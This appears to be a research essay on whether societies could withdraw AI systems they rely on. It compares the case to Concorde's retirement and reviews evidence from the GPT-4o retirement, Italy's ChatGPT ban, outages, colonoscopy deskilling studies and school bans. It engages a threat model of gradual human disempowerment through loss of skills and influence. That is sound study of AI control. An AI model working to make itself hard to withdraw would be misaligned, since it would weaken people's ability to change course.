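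Supersonic flight is an example of the feedback Jedlička has in mind. Sonic booms annoyed people, the United States banned supersonic flight over its land, and the ban removed most of the market. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they think it might fail because people would be losing the things they resist with, such as their bargaining power and the influence of their votes. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. The American ban came three years before Concorde carried its first passenger, when few people had anything to lose from it.

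### The argument from Concorde

The case for using Concorde as a counterexample is strongest when it leaves aside how likely the withdrawal of AI is, or how painful it would be:

1. From 1976 to 2003, Concorde gave its passengers a capability that ordinary airliners did not offer.
2. Its operators withdrew it with nothing equivalent to replace it, and nobody has restored the capability since.
3. Its passengers went back to a slower way of meeting the same need, and society carried on.
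4. Therefore, better performance does not by itself make a technology impossible to withdraw.
5. The conditions that allowed people to do without Concorde also hold for AI systems, or people could create them.
6. Therefore, societies could withdraw AI systems they have come to use, and accept worse performance.

The history supports the argument as far as the fourth step, which is enough to refute the view that technology only ever moves forward. It does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that competition, lost skills and lost influence would prevent people from going back. They never claim that people cling to whatever performs best. Concorde counts against them only if its operators withdrew it despite similar pressures, so the argument depends on its claim that AI is like Concorde in the ways that matter.

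### Has anyone made this argument?

Nobody appears to have published the argument that Concorde's retirement is evidence that AI could be withdrawn. Some writers have treated Concorde as an exception to the usual course of progress without mentioning AI. Others have drawn lessons for AI from technologies that people gave up or never pursued, but have left out Concorde.

*As Concorde goes, so do we*, a column from the week of British Airways' last Concorde flight, reposted by NBC News Clone, comes closest to the premise. The columnist listed stagecoaches, paddlewheels and ocean liners, and could not think of another case in which people had "settle[d] for something less" when a technology's time was over. *Is the aviation sector ready for another supersonic age*, an article from the IET, a British engineering institution, calls supersonic flight a "singular anomaly". If they are right, the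 argument from Concorde rests on a single unusual case.

Technological progress often stops. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, covers eleven measures of performance, such as the height of buildings and the efficiency of tractors, and reports 18 plateaus lasting 21 years on average. It does not cover the speed of airliners. During a plateau, people normally keep the best performance they have reached, but airline passengers lost it in 2003, when the fastest speed they could buy fell from Mach 2 to about Mach 0.85.

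Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint is ordinary. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She also describes a delay that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

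Concorde would not fit well in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harms that would mostly fall on others. British Airways and Air France retired Concorde because of costs that they bore themselves. The American ban on supersonic flight over land fits better, since the country gave up faster travel to protect people on the ground.

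The legal scholar Matthijs Maas also collects cases of technological restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes French hovertrains, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet internet, and notes that countries gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. He thinks historians undercount such cases because a weapon that nobody built leaves little trace. Maas has also described a longer list of about 160 possible cases, including technologies that people abandoned after developing them, a group in which Concorde would belong.

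Maas is cautious about applying these cases to AI. He found that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to pay off and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. All three were true of Concorde to some degree. It took 13 years to carry its first paying passenger, Airbus eventually controlled its type certificate, and people objected to its noise. Maas thinks these features are weak or absent in AI.

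Most of the cases that Grace and Maas describe also involve technologies that people delayed or never built, which are easier to do without than those people have come to rely on. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (Heninger, 2023) gives the example of American nuclear power. In 1973 the government expected it to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. Heninger thinks this probably slowed economic growth, but the country did not collapse. But nobody had to close a factory or retrain a workforce, because the unbuilt reactors had never produced any electricity.

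Concorde was in service for 27 years, so it is better evidence about withdrawal than most of these cases. But it was chosen because it was withdrawn, and therefore cannot show how often technologies are withdrawn.

### Users and fallbacks

Concorde had few users. The two airlines carried about 62,500 Concorde passengers in 2002, while a popular AI system may have millions of users. With more users, there are more people to object to a withdrawal and more to share the costs. Airbus's forecast implied perhaps £8 million to £20 million a year in extra costs for British Airways, or about £220 to £550 for each of its Concorde passengers. Ten million users could cover the same amount for 80p to £2 each. High fixed costs are therefore much less likely to end a popular AI service.

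The best reply is that a small group of users can be harder to defy than a large one. Concorde's regular passengers included company chairmen and television presenters, who could get a hearing from ministers and newspapers more easily than most people, but they could not save it. Millions of people who each find an AI system mildly useful might resist its withdrawal less. This is a fair point, but Concorde's passengers may have resisted less because they had a good alternative.

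Subsonic flights already had far more empty seats than Concorde had passengers, so nobody had to build an aircraft or train a pilot to carry those passengers when Concorde retired.

The fallback for an AI system is often a group of people who know how to do the work themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues expect such groups to disappear. If a tenth of the people in a profession left each year and nobody replaced them, 59 per cent would remain after five years, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after 20. The fallback for Concorde was subsonic aircraft, and airlines bought more and better ones throughout its career.

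Organisations could prevent this decline. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and switchover procedures tested in advance. The fallback could also be older software or a less capable AI model, neither of which deteriorates through lack of use. The less capable model would be of little use, though, if it shared the flaw that led people to withdraw AI.

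Keeping a fallback also costs money. A bank that employs people to do work its AI system can do has higher costs than one that does not, and in most years it gets nothing in return. A bank under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to let those people go. Airlines never faced this choice with Concorde, because their fallback was ordinary flights, which were their main business and paid for themselves.

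### Rivals and dependent systems

Neither British Airways nor Air France had to worry in 2003 that a competitor would gain by keeping Concorde. Both stopped flying it that year, and Airbus refused to support the aircraft for anyone else. Even if Virgin Atlantic had taken over the aircraft, it would have won at most a few hundred passengers a day on a route where several airlines carried thousands.

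AI could give those who keep it a much larger advantage than Concorde did, and the advantage could grow. Concorde's retirement added four hours to its passengers' crossings, and that loss did not grow from year to year. If AI raised a country's economic growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, a country that gave it up would be 9 per cent poorer after ten years than if it had kept it, and 22 per cent poorer after 25. In 2023, one participant in the discussion of Heninger's essay thought policymakers might expect powerful AI to have an effect of about this size. A larger effect would make doing without AI even harder.

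There are two good replies. First, countries sometimes leave a race before it is over. The United States cancelled its supersonic airliner in 1971, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union were still developing theirs, and its aircraft industry does not seem to have suffered. Second, Grace points out that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, without any explicit agreement between them, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive.

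Concorde's earlier history supports the claim that AI could not be withdrawn. Britain joined the project partly so that France would not build the aircraft alone, and its ministers then could not get out, even though Concorde had no passengers yet. Ministers might find it even harder to abandon an AI system that their economy depended on.

Almost nothing depended on Concorde. A few executives had arranged their working lives around it, but no hospital, bank or power station relied on it. Concorde itself depended on Airbus, Rolls-Royce and the airports, among others.

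An AI system may be part of many other services, and switching it off then interrupts them too. It also does not undo what people and other software have already done based on its output. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that control depends on whether people can find, observe and isolate the parts of a process, who has the authority to act, and how much else relies on the system. The airlines had no such difficulty with Concorde, because they knew where all 12 aircraft were and could ground one without disrupting anything beyond its own timetable.

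On the other hand, organisations can choose how much they let other services depend on AI, and can find out how much they do by rehearsing its withdrawal. Concorde's passengers had an unplanned rehearsal when it was out of service for 15 months after the crash, and many had made other arrangements by the time it returned. AI also depends on suppliers. Heninger points out that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. If one of them stopped, AI companies might find it as hard to replace as British Airways found Airbus. This dependence would make AI easier to withdraw, but it would not prepare the hospitals and banks for the withdrawal.

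### Profits and decisions

By 2003 Air France was losing money on Concorde, and British Airways was at best close to breaking even. In the late 1990s, when Concorde was profitable, British Airways planned to keep it flying for another decade or more. So the retirement is not evidence that people will withdraw a technology that still makes money.

The AI systems people would most want to withdraw might be both profitable and dangerous, so the best evidence from Concorde is its grounding in 2000, not its retirement. Regulators took a profitable aircraft out of service within weeks of a crash because they thought the same accident could happen again. They did not wait for a replacement, and passengers coped. But the grounding was never meant to be permanent, and the airlines paid for safety work to end it.

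Other technologies offer stronger evidence than Concorde that people will give up large benefits for safety. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and attributes the lack of progress to opposition from scientists and environmental groups. It puts the value of the nuclear power that some countries have rejected at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) says that the group has studied in depth only these two cases and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

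Of these cases, Germany's decision in 2011 to shut down its nuclear power plants is the closest to withdrawing a dangerous AI system. The plants were in use, and the government closed them for political reasons. Like Concorde's passengers, the Germans had a fallback, because other power stations could supply the same grid. The government's motive makes this a better comparison than Concorde, but neither case shows what happens when there is nothing to go back to.

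The decision to retire Concorde was also made by very few people. Two airlines and a manufacturer ended the service, and the British and French governments let them. Society did not weigh up supersonic travel and decide to live without it, and the remaining passengers accepted the loss because they had no say.

Supporters of the argument could reply that it does not matter who decides. If the question is only whether people can cope with worse performance, a forced loss is as informative as a chosen one, and perhaps more so, because people have less time to prepare for it. A few companies also control many AI systems and could withdraw one without asking its users.

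The reply works for that question, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people in general would still have the power to change course. The public did not use any such power over Concorde in either direction. Ministers tried for almost 20 years to stop the project and failed, and admirers who wanted to keep it flying in 2003 also failed. The history shows that companies can withdraw a technology, but it gives little reason to think that voters could.

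### Where the likeness is closest, and where it is weakest

AI includes both small commercial products and systems that whole economies may come to rely on. The table compares Concorde with one example of each.

| | Concorde in 2003 | A costly, specialised AI service | General AI built into many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Tens of thousands a year | A few organisations | Much of the population |
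| Fallback | Ordinary flights with empty seats | Older software, or specialists who still do the work | Human skills that may have decayed |
| Gain to rivals who keep it | Very small | Usually small | Possibly large and growing |
| What depends on it | Almost nothing | A few users' routines | Many services, which also depend on each other |
| Finances | Losing money or close to it | Losing money | Profitable for many of its users |
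| Who could end it | Three companies | Its supplier | No single company or government |

A specialised AI service could end much as Concorde did. Suppose 20 hospitals use an AI system to read a rare kind of scan. The supplier spends £4 million a year keeping it accurate, secure and approved by regulators, and charges each hospital £200,000. Eight hospitals leave to save money. The supplier now needs £333,000 from each of the other 12, and when several refuse to pay, it closes the service. Another company offers to run the service, but the supplier will not hand over the model or its testing records, just as Airbus would not pass on Concorde's type certificate.

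The hospitals would go back to specialists, and patients might wait longer for their results. Concorde is good evidence that this could happen and that the users would adapt, but it also suggests that nobody would consult the patients about the decision.

Restarting a withdrawn AI service should cost far less than restoring a Concorde, though the service would still need new approvals and people who understood it. Concordes deteriorated once they stopped flying, and the companies that had made their parts closed down. An AI model is a set of files, which a supplier can store for almost nothing and run years later on different computers. In Dixit's model, a closure is less likely to be permanent when restarting costs little.

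That helps the hospitals, but it also makes a dangerous system harder to withdraw permanently. Twelve Concordes were easy to keep track of, and none could carry passengers without a regulator's approval. If thousands of people have copies of an AI model, some could keep running it in secret. Heninger, who is optimistic about restraint, accepts that it is much easier to stop people inventing a technology than to stop it spreading once it exists.

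Concorde is least informative about general AI that many institutions have built into their work. Concorde passengers needed only a seat on another plane. If a government withdrew AI that tax offices, courts, banks and freight companies all used, each of them would need a working fallback at the same time, and those fallbacks might rely on one another. For example, bank staff checking loans by hand would need records from a tax office that was itself short of trained people. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards which look separate can fail together if they rely on the same systems.

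It might still be possible to withdraw general AI. Jedlička may be right that people would object long before they became so dependent. A government could also remove AI from one task at a time, starting where people still know how to do the work, and require other institutions to keep up the skills they would need without it. But Concorde's operators never had to do either of these things. Better evidence would come from how well staff managed at organisations that have already lost an AI system they used every day.

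## What has happened when people have had to do without an AI system?

Most people who have lost an AI system so far have moved to another one. Their experience shows how hard it is to change supplier, but provides little evidence about whether people accept worse performance. Better evidence comes from cases in which people went back to older tools or did the work themselves, as has happened during outages, in experiments and, for four weeks in 2023, in Italy.

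### Switching to another AI

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new AI model, GPT-5, and removed an older one, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and the figure excludes anyone who wanted GPT-4o but did not pay for access.

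OpenAI offered these users a replacement, GPT-5, that beat GPT-4o on most tests. But people who liked GPT-4o's warmer manner did not see the new model as a substitute. OpenAI partly reversed its first withdrawal of GPT-4o but went ahead with the second despite more protests, so the remaining users had to accept it.

The US government's removal of Claude, a rival system made by Anthropic, was also mostly a switch to other AI systems. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).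 It was still testing them more than three months after the president's order, so even a large customer with several suppliers to choose from could not switch quickly.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to one of Anthropic's most capable models, so some officials may have had to manage with less. At the time, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, was warning that advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence. As an intelligence agency, the NSA is unlikely to publish how well its staff coped.

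Private customers lost access that month too. After the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, Anthropic said it would disable both for everyone (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Customers could still switch to Anthropic's competitors, and by November Anthropic had released a newer version, Fable 5.2.

The government's own ban held only in part. In August a federal judge called its actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). In September, FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* reported that the commerce secretary had suggested the company and the president were now "in tune", but that a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.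 Later that month an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply-chain-risk designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. That designation still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Other agencies could buy Claude again. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, had a deal offering it for $1 per user. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reported that that deal would run until the end of October. The replacement gives agencies 40 per cent off Anthropic's usage charges, with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The GSA was advertising these discounts eight months after the president's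 order, while another part of the government considered Claude a security risk.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access from Italian internet addresses. The authority allowed the service back on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the authority gave no warning and did not act for economic reasons. The ban was therefore useful to researchers, because Italians had not prepared for it and it was not a response to their output.

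Three studies of programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, used a method called difference in differences. They measured how much Italians' output changed when the ban began, then subtracted the change over the same days in nearby countries that still had ChatGPT. The difference should be the effect of the ban, provided nothing else affected output in Italy alone.

| Study | Programmers | Part of the ban covered | Main result |
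|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | First five or so working days | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | First four working days | No significant overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | All four weeks | Productivity fell by 6.4% |

The 50 per cent fall is the most dramatic result but has the weakest support. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found it only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only in releases of finished software. Only about 2.4 per cent of these users released software on a given day. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

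Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They found that the ban made Italians about a third less likely to close an "issue", such as a bug report, on a given day, but had no other significant overall effect. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they could not recognise as faulty, or that it may just have distracted them.

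Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared the eight weeks before the ban with the ban period and the four weeks after it, and found that beginners' productivity depended on ChatGPT the most. Italians also took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less while they had no access. Once access returned, they reviewed and discussed other people's code 9.6 per cent more.

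The longer study is probably the better guide to what people lose, since a few days is too short to see the effect on most software projects. Even Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the beginners' gains shrank after the first two days. But a loss of 6.4 per cent is modest, and ChatGPT was only four months old and much less capable than today's systems. GitHub Copilot, a specialised coding assistant, also remained available, so some of the programmers still had AI to help them.

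Others evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. These figures do not show how many people reached ChatGPT. If many did, the studies underestimate the effects of a complete ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky describe their results as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion was too limited to affect their results much. Many companies prohibit such tools on work computers, so evasion was probably easier at home.

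Investors seem to have expected the ban to hurt Italian firms. Bertomeu and colleagues compared the firms' share prices during the ban and, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *A cautionary tale* (2023), found damage to both productivity and investment behaviour. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and in early April nobody knew that the ban would last only four weeks.

### A few hours or days without AI

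ChatGPT sometimes fails for everyone at once, and research described by Singapore Management University found that stock trading volume during outages was roughly 10 per cent below average. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. By comparison, earlier research found that a power cut affecting 0.5 per cent of American electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3 to 7 per cent on its first full day.

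Small investors reacted similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent during outages and their number of trades by 6.3 per cent. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements.

Neither study shows people accepting worse performance. Some traders could have gone ahead with less information, but these figures reflect traders who traded later or not at all. Waiting is reasonable during an outage of a few hours, but it would not help if the chatbot never came back.

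In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a longer absence. They paid 11 frequent users in South Korea about $48 each to go without chatbots and similar AI services for four working days and record each time they wanted one. One participant broke the rules. The other ten were aged 22 to 36, and six were students.

Some of the ten participants did accept lower standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her emails to her professor decided that her English did not have to be perfect. Participants found ordinary web searches tiring and often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. An English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Others gave up on tasks or saved them for the end of the study, much as the traders had waited for ChatGPT to return.

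The participants also benefited, because they understood their work better when they had reasoned it through themselves, and felt that it belonged to them. Several had been reluctant to ask other people for help, but some who asked found people more useful than AI.

The study probably missed the people who would have struggled most. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and doubted she could. Participants also knew they could leave at any time and would have AI back within days.

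### Do doctors keep their skills?

If people have to take over from an AI system, it matters whether they can still do the work as well as before. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the examinations done without it with those from the three months before it arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average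 of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without AI.

The fall may have had other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients in the two periods also differed, although the fall remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. The centres with the best initial results saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so it is unclear whether the doctors missed the most dangerous growths.

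A Norwegian trial, published in June 2026 as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested more directly what happens when AI is taken away. Its 13 doctors carried out 5,013 examinations in total, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors in each study found a growth. The Polish figures count adenomas and the Norwegian ones count any polyp of at least five millimetres, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

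| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors, and they did no worse after it was taken away than before they had it. It made no significant difference to the experienced doctors at any stage. But the trial does not rule out a loss of skill. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had also gained well over a year of experience by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline.

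Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have come to rely on it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors could recover their lost skill once the AI has gone. That would help anyone planning to withdraw an AI system, but a randomised trial would have to confirm it.

Other research points in the same direction as the Norwegian trial. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and found no decline in the rooms without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), studied only six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations.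 A review from September 2026, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on loss of skill inconsistent. Another from October, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as an early signal and adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

All these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies before using AI or while using it part of the time. None of the studies covers the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which people stop learning a job because they expect AI to do it.

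### Giving up sooner

People who lose an AI system may also stop trying. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help with reading comprehension problems and 83 did not. The researchers took the AI away for the last three problems. The people who had used it solved 76 per cent of these, against 89 per cent for the others, and skipped more of them. Earlier experiments with mathematics problems produced the same pattern.

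People who lost access to AI in the experiment did worse than they probably would have if they had never had it. This may be because they had relied on help while people without AI practised, or because problems feel harder once help is gone. The experiment covered only the first few minutes after the AI was taken away, so it does not show whether people's persistence would return after a week.

School bans could provide evidence over a longer period. In September 2026 New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Students would fall back on teachers, books and their own effort. Unlike the Pentagon, the districts do not want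 them to switch to another AI.

The districts may not see their bans as accepting worse performance. A student's essay may be worse without AI, but schools set essays so that students learn to write. Whether the bans help depends on how much students were learning with AI and whether they stop using it at home.

Supervision seems to help keep people from using AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers let some students use AI in a first session and had everyone write without it a week later. In the first session, an AI-text detector flagged 22 percentage points more of the essay text from students who were allowed AI than from the others. In the second session, there was no significant difference between the groups. Schools can probably achieve something similar in a classroom, but not with homework.

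### Who agreed to the loss?

The table sets out who ended access in each case and how the people who lost it responded.

| Case | Who decided | Fallback | How long it lasted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | A newer model | Days for subscribers, then retired in 2026 | Protest and partial reversal, then acquiescence |
| Claude in the US government | The president and the Pentagon | Competitors' models | Partly reversed within eight months | Agencies complied, Anthropic sued |
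| ChatGPT in Italy | The data protection authority | Copilot, web searches, own skills | Four weeks | Evasion by some, acquiescence by others |
| ChatGPT outages | Nobody | Other tools, or waiting | Usually hours | Fewer trades |
| Korean diary study | The participants | Web searches, other people | Four working days | Consent |
| Norwegian colonoscopy trial | The researchers and doctors | The doctors' own skills | The final phase of the trial | Consent by the doctors |
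| American school bans | Two school districts | Teachers, books, own effort | Began in autumn 2026 | Too early to tell |

Only the volunteers in the Korean study and the Norwegian doctors clearly consented, and both groups had agreed to a limited experiment. The patients had less say, although a missed growth would harm them and not the doctor. The Polish trial had permission to go ahead without their consent. The Norwegian trial did not need patients' consent either, but they could opt out of having their results recorded.

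Indifference is harder to find in these studies, because people who hardly notice a withdrawal do not protest or look for a way round it. The Italian figures are consistent with a good deal of indifference. Most programmers' output barely changed in the first few days, perhaps because many did not yet rely on ChatGPT.
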